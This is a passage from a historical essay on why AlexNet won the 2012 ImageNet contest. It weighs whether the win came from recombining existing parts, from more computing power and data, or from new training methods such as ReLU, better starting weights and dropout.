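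Convolutional networks are therefore also a recombination of older parts, and an easy one compared with the attempts of the 1960s. Training the filters only required smooth enough neurons, and sharing weights between positions caused no difficulty because the slopes from each position add up.

AlexNet's smaller parts have long histories too. By Schmidhuber's account, Fukushima introduced ReLU neurons in 1969. Yamaguchi and colleagues used max-pooling, AlexNet's type of pooling, for speech in 1990, and Juan Weng and colleagues applied it to images in 1993. Dropout is the newest item on the Toronto team's list, but Schmidhuber calls it a version of the "stochastic delta rule", which Stephen Hanson published in 1990. This is the weakest of these claims, since similarity between the two methods does not show that the older one would have done the same job in a network of AlexNet's size.

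### How ImageNet came together

Before ImageNet, Fei-Fei Li made a smaller image collection called Caltech 101, which held 9,000 pictures in 101 categories. She found candidates with Google's image search and checked them by hand over a few months. Caltech 101 became a standard test for computer vision, and Li noticed that programs tended to do better when they learned from more pictures, and more varied ones.

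At Princeton, Li wanted her image dataset to cover every kind of object people commonly see. The vision scientist Irving Biederman had estimated that an average person recognises about 30,000 kinds. A colleague told her about WordNet, which catalogued 140,000 words. Li removed the verbs, the adjectives and the nouns for things nobody can photograph, such as "truth", which left about 22,000 categories. WordNet's makers had wanted to organise a vocabulary, but their work gave Li a ready-made list of things to look for.

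Image search then supplied huge numbers of candidate pictures, and checking them became the bottleneck. Li and her student Jia Deng planned to hire undergraduates, but calculated that even with a streamlined procedure the work would take more than 18 years. Amazon Mechanical Turk, launched a couple of years earlier, cut that to two years. Li's team paid three people to look at each of 14 million pictures, which comes to about 42 million judgements, or roughly 58,000 a day, not counting any pictures the workers rejected.

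ImageNet resembles the video call described earlier. Its long list of categories was of little use without pictures. Web search found the pictures, but there were too many for a few students to check. A large online workforce could check them, but it would have had little to do without the list and the search results. Web search and the workforce both came from internet companies, and the workforce became available only in the mid-2000s. Whether the parts were already there therefore depends on the year. In 1995, they did not include a picture collection like ImageNet, because nobody had a practical way to make one.

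### A chip for games

Nvidia introduced its first GPU in 1999, for games such as *Quake* that redraw a three-dimensional world many times a second.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, suspected that scientists could use the same GPUs for jobs such as weather simulation and oil exploration, and the company announced CUDA for them in 2006. With CUDA, a programmer writes a "kernel", a short program that runs on a single unit of the chip, and the GPU runs many copies of it on different pieces of the data. Huang was not thinking specifically of neural networks, but their arithmetic happened to suit this design. In a convolutional network, for example, each copy of the kernel could apply a filter at a different position.

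CUDA made graphics chips easier to program, though people had run neural networks on them before it. Schmidhuber credits Jung and Oh with doing this in 2004 for networks with few layers, and he dates the first GPU versions of convolutional networks to 2006. In 2009, Hinton's group used CUDA to train a speech recognition network, and the quality surprised Hinton. He told about a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia cards, and Nvidia later turned down his request for a free one.

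### What was left to join

Set out by date, the joins show how much the Toronto team inherited.

| Parts joined | Who and when |
|---|---|
| Convolution and backpropagation | Waibel, 1987, for speech; LeCun's group from 1989, for images |
| A shallow neural network and a GPU | Jung and Oh, 2004 |
| A convolutional network and a GPU | 2006 |
| WordNet, image search and Mechanical Turk | Li's group, published 2009 |
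| A neural network and CUDA | Hinton's group, by 2009, for speech |
| A deep network, plain backpropagation and a GPU | Cireşan, in Schmidhuber's group, 2010, for handwritten digits |
| ImageNet and a learning program | the first contest entrants, 2010 |
| A deep convolutional network, GPUs and ImageNet | Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012 |

The work in every row except the last was finished by 2010. Schmidhuber's group also entered a GPU-trained convolutional network in smaller image contests in 2011, though he and others disagree about how much the results matter. By the time Krizhevsky started on ImageNet, other people had shown that most pairs of the main parts worked together. His team combined all of the parts on one large problem. The earlier pairings are the view's best evidence because they show that the parts were compatible, which a list of old inventions would not.

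The claim that the field wasted the twenty years after LeCun's first networks is hard to defend, because ImageNet appeared only in 2009. That leaves three years before the 2012 contest. Krizhevsky spent about one of them adjusting settings, and the team published dropout only a few months before the contest. At most about two years remain in which all the parts were available and nobody used them, which is a short delay for a research field.

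### A general theory of invention

The economist W. Brian Arthur argued in *The Nature of Technology* (2009) that a new technology is a new combination of existing technologies, which were once new combinations of still older ones. A reader commenting on Understanding AI's history summarised this argument and applied it to AlexNet.

AlexNet fits the first half of this view well, since the Toronto team could name the source of nearly every part. ImageNet and the convolutional network fit the second half, because they were combinations before they became parts of something larger. Backpropagation fits less well. Linnainmaa and the others used the chain rule, which was three centuries old, but their contribution was an order of calculation that avoids repeating work, and calling that a combination stretches the word. The smooth neuron is another awkward case, because it replaced the threshold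 inside an existing part and didn't combine any parts.

Arthur's claim, as the reader put it, also leaves out how quickly parts improve. An account that only lists which parts were combined treats a 2004 GPU and a 2012 GPU as the same part, even though the 2012 one was faster.

The same reader went too far in concluding that the conventional wisdom before 2012 had been right, and that the parts of AlexNet worked only in combination. Convolutional networks trained with backpropagation were reading cheques in the 1990s, and GPUs were already rendering games. Researchers could reasonably say that convolutional networks had given disappointing results when LeCun and others tried them on larger and more complex images. The conventional wisdom was right about the combinations people had tested, but many researchers also expected untested combinations to fail.

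### If everything is a recombination

If Arthur is right, recombination cannot explain why AlexNet won, because its competitors were recombinations too. The Tokyo team also combined older methods, ran them on the same contest images and lost by a wide margin.

Defenders of the view can reply that they mean specifically that the 2012 network needed very few changes to its parts, and that the parts had been ready for some time. This claim would be false if the win had depended on a learning procedure that nobody had before 2012, or if some part had become good enough only that year. Calling the network a "recombination" does not by itself rule out either possibility.

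A small change can be hard to find. In the 1960s, training multilayer networks required replacing a step function with a smooth curve. The change takes one line on paper, and it appeared in a book by the field's leading researcher, yet Widrow and Hoff worked on the problem for years without it. So even if the 2012 network changed few things, that is little evidence that it was easy to achieve. Whether ReLU, dropout and careful starting weights were minor in the same sense depends on how networks performed without them.

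The dates also support the view only in part. Backpropagation, convolution and, by a narrower margin, CUDA had been ready "for some time" by 2012, but ImageNet had been available for only three years.

### The labour of joining

Krizhevsky's fast GPU code and his way of dividing the network between two cards came from neither the 1989 networks nor CUDA. A critic could fairly say that describing the work as combining parts that were "already there" overlooks these inventions.

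The strength of the objection depends on the kind of work. Splitting the network across two cards got around a memory shortage that newer cards had removed by 2014, so it mattered in 2012 but added no lasting idea. The GPU code is a stronger case, since the team could not have trained so large a network in a week without it. But other groups had already written GPU code for convolutional networks, so Krizhevsky improved on a known approach. Li's labelling system is similar. Nothing in it was new to science, but it took her group two years and nearly exhausted the money.

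This was skilled work that few people chose to do. Li's contest opened in 2010 with 11 teams, and fewer entered in 2011. Nobody entered a deep neural network in either year, though the training pictures and CUDA were both available. Defenders of the view can take that as evidence that researchers did not believe in the combination, while someone who stresses the labour can conclude that it was hard to build. The entry lists fit both readings because they do not show who tried and gave up without entering.

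Krizhevsky already had suitable code when Sutskever persuaded him to try ImageNet, which suggests that his choice of problem depended on belief. After a year of engineering, the team released its code, so the next group could start with a GPU-trained convolutional network as an existing part.

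## The view that computing power and data were what had been missing

Hinton attributes the long wait mostly to small datasets and slow computers. He had expected quicker success in 1986, after his group trained a small network on 104 facts about family trees and found that its learned weights encoded each person's nationality, generation and branch of the family. In a podcast interview after his 2024 Nobel Prize, he told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell that the group then thought it could solve everything. He now thinks they were right about the method and just "needed more data and more compute".

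### Hinton's changing list of reasons

By the 1990s most machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation. Hinton's 2015 lecture slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, begin with the faults people saw in it. It needed labelled data, but almost all data is unlabelled. It was very slow in networks with several hidden layers, the layers between input and output. It could also get stuck in a poor local optimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the error even though better settings exist.

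Later in the same slides he writes that "we all drew the wrong conclusions about why it failed" and gives four reasons of his own. Labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, and computers were millions of times too slow. Researchers also chose the starting weights badly and used the wrong type of neuron.

The worry about local optima shows how a shortage of computing power can look like a flaw in the method. Hinton told Galanos (2024), in an interview about the history of AI at Edinburgh, that people believed in the problem for many years without measuring a trained network's curvature in every direction to see whether it had reached the bottom of a valley. In Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth* (2019), LeCun says that valleys bad enough to trap a network are fairly rare, and that networks only just big enough for their task get stuck more easily than larger ones. A researcher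 with a slow computer would have trained the smaller networks and could easily have concluded that backpropagation was at fault.

Hinton's list of what had been missing has varied over the years. In Communications of the ACM's *Deep Learning Comes of Age* (2013), he named slow computers, too little labelled data and the lack of a good way to set the starting weights. He added the type of neuron in 2015. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton mention only labelled data and computation, and in an epilogue they call Li's dataset the essential thing that had been missing. In the interview with Mitchell, Hinton described better neurons and better ways to prevent overfitting as "other little problems". He put the benefit of dropout at about one percent.

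Later experience may explain the shorter list. Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher who had doubted neural networks, wrote in Communications of the ACM in 2017 that dropout was "not so crucial any more" and that fears of overfitting had proved overblown. But he was describing the networks of 2017, and the 2012 network overfitted badly without dropout, so his remark doesn't show that dropout mattered little when Toronto won.

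### How much had changed

LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, gives figures for the machines of the 1990s, which make it possible to check Hinton's "thousands" and "millions".

| Quantity | Earlier | 2012 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed of one machine | about 10 million operations a second (a typical 1990s workstation) | about 1 trillion (one GPU) | 100,000-fold |
| Weights in a convolutional network | 60,000 (LeCun's 1998 network) | 60 million (AlexNet) | 1,000-fold |
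| Labelled pictures in one collection | tens of thousands (typical before the large collections) | 1.2 million (the contest's training set) | roughly 20- to 100-fold |

If each machine had run at the speed in the table, training AlexNet, which took six days on two GPUs, would have taken about 3,300 years on a 1990s workstation. Even a simple convolutional network for handwritten characters could take weeks to train on such a machine.

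LeCun says that backpropagation became practical only when workstations approached a million steps a second, each a multiplication followed by an addition. Two GPUs could do about a trillion a second, a million times as many. Hinton's "millions" refers to 1986, when computers were slower still, so his figure is about right.

His figure of "thousands" for the data depends on which datasets are compared. The contest's training set was more than 11,000 times the size of the family-tree set, but the family-tree task was a toy problem. The contest set was only tens of times larger than the image collections of the 2000s. LeCun adds that a few tasks, including handwriting and speech recognition, already had large datasets before the internet. So the shortage of data was much worse in some fields than in others.

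Only part of the gain in speed came from switching to graphics chips. Hinton told researchers in 2009 that a GPU would run their programs about thirty times as fast. Ordinary progress in processors would then account for the remaining factor of roughly 3,000. By the same ratio, AlexNet's six-day run would have taken about six months on an ordinary processor, and Krizhevsky could have completed two full runs in his year of experiments instead of about sixty. These estimates are rough, because the factor of thirty is a round number from work on speech. They suggest that by 2012 an ordinary processor could have trained the finished network, but nobody could have found the right settings that way in a reasonable time.

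### Speech came first

Speech recognition allows a partial test of the claim about data, because it had large labelled datasets well before computer vision did. Hinton credits these to the speech programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, which wanted data for comparing systems. In 2009 his students George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed trained a deep network to identify the basic sounds in recordings. It got 23.0% of them wrong, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier system, which averaged several models. By 2011 Microsoft researchers had used a deep network to cut the error on a standard industry benchmark from 24% to about 16%.

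The same laboratory, with the same kind of chip, succeeded first in the field that already had the data. That supports Hinton's view, although he also says that speech is an easier problem than vision. However, John Platt of Microsoft said in 2013 that speech recognition had been stuck at about 24% for more than a decade. If large datasets were available for most of that time, something else was holding speech recognition back. It could have been computing power, but it could also have been a training method, because the 2009 network used unsupervised pre-training, which set its weights from unlabelled recordings before it was trained on any labels.

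### Sutton's general rule

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) extends the argument to the whole of AI. Richard Sutton, known for his work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), begins with the falling cost of computation. He argues that researchers tend to plan as if their computing power will stay the same, which makes building in human knowledge of the problem the quickest way to improve a system. This helps at first, but the gains level off, while two general methods, search and learning, keep improving as computers get faster.

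His examples include the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by deep search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In vision, he says, researchers once looked for edges or used SIFT features, and modern networks have discarded these methods. The 2012 contest fits this description well, since the hand-designed methods of Toronto's closest rivals seemed to be near their limit.

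A weak point in Sutton's vision example is that convolution is also human knowledge. It assumes that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern can appear anywhere in a picture. Krizhevsky and colleagues defended these assumptions by arguing that even ImageNet was too small to specify the task of object recognition, so the network needed "lots of prior knowledge" to make up for the missing data. Sutton allows for convolution, but he gives no way of telling in advance which built-in knowledge will last.

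The 2017 prologue makes a related claim, that hand-engineered methods "do not scale as well" as learning. If so, a learned network's lead should widen as the collection grows. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported results on two collections of different sizes:

| Test | Training pictures | AlexNet's top-5 error | Best published rival | Fewer errors than the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 contest, 1,000 categories | 1.2 million | 17.0% | 25.7% | 34% |
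| ImageNet in 2009, 10,184 categories | about 4.5 million | 40.9% | 60.9% | 33% |

The network's relative lead was almost the same on both collections, so the 2012 results give no evidence that the lead widened with more data. This is a poor test, though, because the larger collection also had ten times as many categories and the network used on it had an extra layer.

Chen Sun and colleagues (2017) later tested the effect of data more directly. They trained networks on up to 300 million images, about eight doublings of the contest's 1.2 million, and found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of images, so each doubling added about the same amount. This supports the claim that more data helps, even far beyond the size of ImageNet. It fits less well with the idea that ImageNet crossed some threshold, because a logarithmic curve has no sudden step. But they measured this curve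 on very large collections, and it may not hold for a few thousand pictures, where a large network might hardly work at all.

Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in 2012 that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". By 2015 the error of such networks had fallen by a further factor of three. In their 2017 epilogue, they attributed this to better hardware, more layers and "a host of technical advances", so the improvement did not come from waiting alone.

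### Ideas that suit the chip

LeCun thinks hardware also affects which ideas people have. From the 1950s to the 1980s, he writes, neural networks used neurons that could only be on or off, largely because multiplication took so much computation. If every input is 0 or 1, a neuron only has to add up weights. Backpropagation needs smooth neurons, which require multiplication. This is another reason Widrow and Hoff kept their threshold in the 1960s.

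Sara Hooker argues more broadly in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, and not because it is better than its rivals. She and Sutton agree that computing power matters a great deal, but Sutton would take AlexNet's victory as evidence that learning is the better approach. On Hooker's account, it may show only that convolutional networks suited a chip built for games, and other combinations of parts may have lost because nobody made a chip for them.

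Neural networks are good evidence for Hooker's argument, because researchers dropped them in the 1990s and took them up again once GPUs could train them. The chips that LeCun's colleagues at Bell Labs built after 1988 fit it less easily. One of them, ANNA, ran convolutional networks about 500 times as fast as the best workstations of the time. Another, Net32k, could do 320 billion operations a second, although its weights could only be −1, 0 or +1. Both came close to commercial use in reading envelopes and cheques, but the company chose software on ordinary signal-processing chips.

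Neural networks went out of fashion even though fast chips had been designed for them. LeCun explains the GPU's success by its wide availability, its flexibility and the software that came with it. Bell Labs had no cheap, fast chip that any graduate student could buy and program. "Computing power" in Hinton's diagnosis therefore has to mean computing power that researchers could use, which depends heavily on software. LeCun's list of causes for the revival includes open-source libraries, along with improved methods, larger datasets and GPUs.

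### Why no deep network won in 2010 or 2011

The main difficulty for this view is that nobody entered a deep network in the first two ImageNet contests, although the images and graphics chips were already available.

Trained on the images from the 2010 contest, Toronto's AlexNet had a top-5 error of 17.0%, compared with 28.2% for that year's winning entry. The data available in 2010 was therefore enough for an 11-point improvement, so a shortage of data cannot explain why the breakthrough came two years later.

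Computing power is harder to rule out as the missing part. Other groups had already run convolutional networks on GPUs, but LeCun says Krizhevsky's code was efficient for very large and deep ones. Hinton says it was much better than anyone else's. If they are right, most teams could not have trained a network of that size in 2010, even though the chips were available.

Defenders of the view can also say that few people believed the combination would work. According to Hinton, LeCun realised that a convolutional network could win the contest and tried to get his students and postdocs to build one, but they all declined. Hinton "didn't really want to work on it" until Sutskever insisted. In about 2012 the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group because it used neural networks and so, in the reviewers' opinion, gave no insight into how to design a vision system.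 Convolutional networks had already set records in tasks such as detecting pedestrians, but LeCun says the field largely ignored them.

Much of this evidence comes from the winners, who have an interest in a story about stubborn opponents, but Malik was one of the opponents and he confirms it. He writes that mainstream vision researchers did not think neural networks could compete with hand-designed features, and that he told Hinton it would take results on the field's own datasets to convince them. The sceptics also caught up quickly. Hinton says that Andrew Zisserman's group at Oxford was building better networks than Toronto's within about a year, which it could hardly have done if the necessary data or chips had been out of reach.

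The reply about belief is convincing, but it weakens the view it is meant to defend. If teams in 2010 lacked conviction and good code, data and chips were no longer the limiting parts. Even the earlier shortage of data was partly a matter of belief. According to Understanding AI, a mentor told Li in 2007 that she had taken the idea of ImageNet "way too far", and Li told an interviewer that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data". Malik also gives a more material cause for the shortage, since the labelled collections depended on people uploading their photographs to sites such as Flickr.

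Computing power and data explain the delay from 1986 to 2009 much better than the delay from 2010 to 2012. A team with good code and conviction might still have failed in 2010, because Nair and Hinton's paper on ReLU neurons came out only that year and the Toronto group did not publish dropout until 2012.

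## The view that new training methods were needed

According to the third view of the 2012 result, good code, conviction and a larger budget would not have been enough in 2010, because the standard training method did not work in networks with many layers. That method was backpropagation from small random weights through layers of sigmoid neurons.

*Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* (Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues, 2007) reported that deep networks had generally performed no better than networks with one or two hidden layers, and often worse. Researchers had seen this for years, but few had reported it because it was a negative result.

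*Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (Glorot and Bengio, 2010) provides stronger evidence, from an experiment with unlimited training data. A program drew small pictures of one or two shapes (triangles, parallelograms and ellipses), and a network had to name the shapes. A network with five hidden layers of sigmoid neurons got 82.6% of the answers wrong, while random guessing among the nine possible answers would get about 89% wrong. A network of the same size with a different type of neuron and different starting weights got 15.6% wrong. Both networks had unlimited pictures to learn from and needed about the same arithmetic for each one, so neither data nor computing power explains the gap.

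### Why deep sigmoid networks stopped learning

The sigmoid's slope shrinks the training signal at every layer. For a neuron's output s between 0 and 1, the slope is s × (1 − s), which peaks at 0.25 when s is 0.5 and falls toward 0 as s approaches 0 or 1.

| Output of each neuron | Slope | Signal left after eight layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1/65,536 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | about 1/230,000,000 |
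| 0.99 | 0.0099 | about 1/10,000,000,000,000,000 |

Sepp Hochreiter, a student of Schmidhuber's in Munich, analysed this shrinking, now called the vanishing gradient problem, in his 1991 diploma thesis. He was working on recurrent networks, which apply the same layer at every step of a sequence, so one processing a hundred steps behaves like a network a hundred layers deep.

Larger weights can offset the shrinking, but they can also push a neuron's sum to where the sigmoid is flatter. A weight of 4 would cancel a slope of 0.25. If the neuron below outputs 1, however, that weight also raises the sum to 4, where the slope is only 0.018. The signal is then multiplied by 4 × 0.018, or about 0.07, so it shrinks faster than before unless the neuron's bias, an adjustable constant added to its sum, brings the total back towards zero.

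A larger step size does not help either, since the later layers receive the full signal and would overshoot. The alternative is to train for longer, but in the mildest case in the table, the first layer would need roughly 65,000 times as many steps as the last one to move as far. That would have used up most of the 100,000-fold gain in speed between a 1990s workstation and a 2012 graphics card, so "whatever the budget" is only a slight exaggeration.

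The table follows a single chain of neurons. In a real layer, each neuron receives the sum of signals from many paths, so the outcome also depends on the weights. Glorot and Bengio therefore looked inside their networks during training. In a network with four hidden sigmoid layers, the outputs of the last hidden layer quickly dropped to nearly 0, where the sigmoid is flat, and began to recover only after about a hundred epochs. In a network with five hidden layers, the outputs never recovered.

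Glorot and Bengio hypothesize that the lower layers transform the picture at random at the start of training, so the last hidden layer carries nothing useful and only adds noise to the answer. Gradient descent would then reduce the loss by pushing that layer's outputs towards 0. A sigmoid neuron's curve is flat there, so this also cuts off the training signal to every layer beneath. A tanh neuron, whose outputs run from −1 to 1, doesn't get trapped because its slope is steepest at 0. LeCun and colleagues had warned in 1998 that the sigmoid slows learning because its outputs do not average zero.

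### Training one layer at a time

The first widely noticed repair avoided the long chain altogether. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, trained a network one layer at a time, and most of this training needed no labels. Each step used a restricted Boltzmann machine, a pair of layers in which one holds the data (pixels, at first) and the other holds feature detectors that are either on or off. The machine switches detectors on in response to a picture, then uses the detectors to rebuild the picture. The training rule compares the two:

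change in weight = step size × (how often the pixel and the detector are on together for real pictures − how often they are on together for rebuilt ones)

If a pixel and a detector are on together in 30% of real pictures and 20% of rebuilt ones, a step size of 0.1 raises the weight between them by 0.01. The weight stops changing when the two percentages match. The researchers then froze the layer and used its detectors' outputs as the data for the next pair of layers. No signal had to pass through more than one layer of weights during this stage, so none could vanish. Finally, the researchers adjusted all the layers together.

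Their network had three hidden layers and about 1.7 million weights. It misread 1.25% of 10,000 handwritten digits, compared with 1.5% for the best backpropagation networks not tailored to the task. The gain was modest, at 25 digits, but the result mattered because a deep network had learned well. They used a method other than backpropagation for the final adjustment. Others soon used backpropagation for that stage, and unsupervised pre-training became the usual way to start training a deep network.

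### Starting weights of the right size

Glorot and Bengio investigated what was wrong with ordinary random starting weights. Researchers usually drew each weight uniformly at random from the range −1/√n to 1/√n, where n is the number of neurons in the previous layer. The variance of each weight (the average of its squared distance from zero) is then 1/(3n). A neuron adds up n terms, so each layer multiplies the variance of the signal by n × 1/(3n), or one third.

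This calculation assumes neurons like tanh that start near zero, where the slope is about 1. Even then, the typical size of the signal falls by a factor of 0.58 per layer, so after eight layers about one eightieth of it remains. The training signal shrinks in the same way as it passes back through the layers.

To keep the signal constant on the way forward, the variance of the weights must be 1/n for the n neurons feeding in. To keep it constant on the way back, it must be 1/m for the m neurons in the layer itself. Both conditions hold only when the layers are of equal size, so Glorot and Bengio took a compromise, a variance of 2/(n + m). In practice this means drawing each weight evenly from the range

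−√6/√(n + m) to +√6/√(n + m)

For two layers of 1,000 neurons, the old range for the initial weights was ±0.032 and the new one is ±0.055. The only change is that the weights start 1.73 times as large. In tanh networks with five hidden layers, this change had the following effect.

| Test | Error with the usual starting weights | Error with the new ones |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn shapes, 9 answers | 27.15% | 15.60% |
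| Handwritten digits | 1.76% | 1.64% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 55.9% | 52.92% |
| Small grey ImageNet pictures, 10 categories | 70.58% | 68.57% |

The error on the drawn shapes fell by almost half, but the gains on photographs were only two or three points.

Hinton and colleagues in Toronto did not need the formula when they tested dropout on the forerunner of AlexNet. They tried different spreads of starting weights until one worked, which usually took a few attempts. They used a spread wide enough to make some neurons' sums positive, because a ReLU neuron whose sum is negative for every picture always has an output and slope of zero and never learns. They set the biases to 1 for the same reason.

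### How ReLU came out of pre-training

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), which later made pre-training unnecessary, began as an improvement to it. The detectors in a restricted Boltzmann machine are either on or off, so they can't represent how strongly a feature is present. In *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Nair and Hinton (2010) considered replacing each detector with infinitely many copies that share its weights but are progressively harder to switch on, and counting how many are on. If the weighted sum is x, the expected count is very close to log(1 + eˣ), which is about 3.05 when x is 3. The much simpler function max(0, x) gives 3, so a single ReLU can approximate all the copies.

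They tested the new neuron on pictures of toys against cluttered backgrounds, with and without pre-training, in networks with two hidden layers.

| Pre-training | Error with on/off neurons | Error with ReLU neurons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 17.6% |
| First layer only | 18.8% | 16.5% |
| Both layers | 18.8% | 15.2% |

The table covers all four combinations of using or not using ReLU and pre-training. The AlexNet paper doesn't report all four combinations for any pair of its parts. Switching to ReLU alone reduced error by 6.0 points, and pre-training both layers alone reduced it by 4.8. Doing both reduced it by 8.4 points, less than the 10.8-point sum of the separate reductions. The benefits overlapped, probably because both changes made the early layers easier to train.

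In a ReLU network, each picture switches some neurons on and leaves the others at zero. The training signal passes at full strength through the neurons that are on, but the neurons that are off block it completely. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) checked whether this blocking might harm training by comparing ReLU with a smooth version that never quite reaches zero. Without pre-training, the smooth version did worse than ReLU on all four of their image collections.

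On most of these collections, pre-training hardly improved the ReLU networks. Their error rose slightly, from 16.40% to 16.46% on the toy pictures and from 32.64% to 32.86% on distorted handwritten characters. Pre-training did help the ReLU network on handwritten digits, cutting its error from 1.43% to 1.20%. Tanh networks still benefited from pre-training, and their error on the toy pictures fell from 19.29% to 17.66%.

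The most useful experiment varied the number of labels. When only a small share of the toy pictures had labels, pre-training on all of them helped the ReLU network a great deal. The advantage shrank as the share grew and vanished when all 233,172 training pictures had labels. Pre-training largely made up for a shortage of labels, which a group with ImageNet no longer faced. So the data view and the training view each explain part of why pre-training went out of use.

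### Dropout

Dropout reduces overfitting, the opposite of the problem caused by vanishing gradients, which keep a network from fitting its training pictures. In a large network, a neuron can learn to be useful only in combination with particular other neurons, for example by correcting their mistakes on a few training pictures. These combinations fail on new pictures. Hinton and colleagues discouraged them by leaving out each hidden neuron with a probability of one half every time they presented a training example, so that no neuron could depend on the others.

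With dropout, each example in effect trains a different, thinner network, and all of these networks share their weights. Averaging many separately trained networks was already a standard way to reduce errors, but it took a lot of computation. Dropout approximates the average in a single run at test time, using the full network with the weights leading out of each hidden neuron halved. If two neurons contribute 4 and 2 to a sum, random omission makes the sum 6, 4, 2 or 0, which averages 3, and halving both contributions also gives 3. For a network with one hidden layer of N neurons, the halved network gives exactly the geometric mean of the predictions of all 2^N thinner networks.

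Hinton and his co-authors compared dropout to two older ideas. One is bagging, a statistical method from the 1990s that trains many models on different random samples of the data and averages their predictions. The other is a theory from evolutionary biology that sexual reproduction favours genes that are useful in many combinations, because it keeps breaking up sets of genes that work only together.

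| Task | Error without dropout | Error with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, plain network | 1.6% (best published) | about 1.3%, or 1.1% when also dropping 20% of the pixels |
| Speech sounds | 22.7% | 19.7% |
| News articles, 50 topics | 31.05% | 29.62% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 16.6% | 15.6% |
| 2010 ImageNet contest, top-1 | 48.6% | 42.4% |

The ImageNet row is the best single piece of evidence for this view. The 2010 contest winner had a top-1 error of 47.2% on these images, and the best published result since then was 45.7%, both with hand-designed features. Toronto's network without dropout had convolution, ReLU, a GPU and more than a million labelled photographs, but its error was 48.6%, slightly worse than the older methods. With dropout and two more layers, its error fell to 42.4%. Even allowing for the added layers, that 6.2-point gain is hard to reconcile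 with the one percent that Hinton later credited to dropout.

### Six years of unlabelled data

Between 2006 and 2012, Hinton's group worked mostly on the assumption that deep networks had to be trained first on unlabelled data, a step called pre-training. Nair and Hinton presented ReLU as a better unit for pre-training, even though in their own table ReLU networks without pre-training beat pre-trained networks of the older neurons. The speech network that impressed Hinton in 2009 was pre-trained, and in July 2012 the group still pre-trained every speech network in its dropout experiments.

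AlexNet then won the contest without unsupervised pre-training. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that they had left it out to simplify their experiments but still expected it to help, particularly if networks grew faster than the supply of labeled data.

In *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), Bengio, LeCun and Hinton distinguish two benefits of pre-training. It gave the network starting weights that backpropagation could improve, and it used unlabelled data to help the network do better on new examples. They call the first benefit "historically important for overcoming the accepted wisdom that deep nets were hard to train" but say it matters much less now that people use ReLU and other later methods. The second has proved very important for language, where unlabelled text is plentiful. They also describe it as a pleasant surprise that ReLU made it possible to train deep networks without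 pre-training.

Speech researchers dropped pre-training soon afterwards. Maas, Hannun and Ng (*Rectifier Nonlinearities Improve Neural Network Acoustic Models*, 2013) trained deep ReLU networks without it, using 300 hours of telephone conversation. Zeiler, Ranzato, Hinton and colleagues (*On Rectified Linear Units For Speech Processing*, 2013) found that ReLU made training faster and simpler.

The six-year detour through pre-training delayed the breakthrough mainly after 2009, when ImageNet became available. A team with ImageNet's labels might have tried plain backpropagation sooner if it had not expected failure. Before then, labels were scarcer, which made pre-training more useful. Work on pre-training also kept people interested in deep networks and led Hinton's group to ReLU.

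### How new were the repairs?

If Fukushima was using rectified neurons in 1969, as Schmidhuber says, then the view seems to count an old part as a new one. Nair and Hinton credit Kevin Jarrett's team with trying max(0, x) in convolutional networks in 2009, and Glorot and colleagues cite recurrent networks from the 1990s that used it. The function was not new, but the 2010 and 2011 papers added the finding that it lets deep networks learn from labels alone. Fukushima did not train his 1979 network with backpropagation, so the slope of its neurons, which is why ReLU matters, did not affect how it learned.

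Another difficulty is that several of AlexNet's additions did not last. Zisserman's group at Oxford tested response normalisation in its 2014 networks, found no benefit and left it out. That counts against any account in which every new feature of AlexNet was essential, but the view that new training methods were needed does not depend on response normalisation, which reduced top-5 error by only 1.2 points in 2012. The later decline of dropout is weaker evidence that AlexNet did not need it, because researchers relied on dropout less once they stopped building networks that, like AlexNet, had most of their weights in a few large layers.

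The most damaging objection to this view is that convolutional networks had already learned well with older types of neuron. LeCun's networks read cheques in the 1990s. Nair and Hinton's best error on the pictures of toys was 15.2%, and they cite a convolutional network from 2007 with an error of 7.2%. They point out that it received the pictures at a higher resolution and had useful assumptions about images built in. The networks tested in both Montreal papers were fully connected, and the fault described there may be much milder in convolutional ones.

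On CIFAR-10, better starting weights cut the error of the fully connected tanh networks by 3 percentage points, and replacing tanh with ReLU cut it by about 2. The lowest error any of them reached was about 50%. Toronto's convolutional network, without dropout, got 16.6%. It also had ReLU, a GPU and a different design, so convolution can't explain the whole difference, but the gains from better starting weights and ReLU were small by comparison.

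Although Bengio, LeCun and Hinton each helped develop the new methods, they name Li's labelled images and Krizhevsky's use of GPUs as the keys to the 2012 victory. They say AlexNet had "a few novelties", including ReLU and dropout, but was basically the kind of network that LeCun's group had been developing for years.

### A new part or an adjustment

If a part is something that already works on its own, then ReLU and the new starting weights are adjustments to backpropagation and convolutional networks rather than parts. ReLU changes a neuron's activation function, and the new method for setting starting weights multiplies the usual random values by 1.73. Neither does anything outside a network. Unsupervised pre-training does count as a part, since a network trained that way could generate pictures of digits by itself, but AlexNet did not use it. Dropout is a doubtful case because it needs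 a network to work on but, like a part, was useful in different systems, improving networks for speech, text and images.

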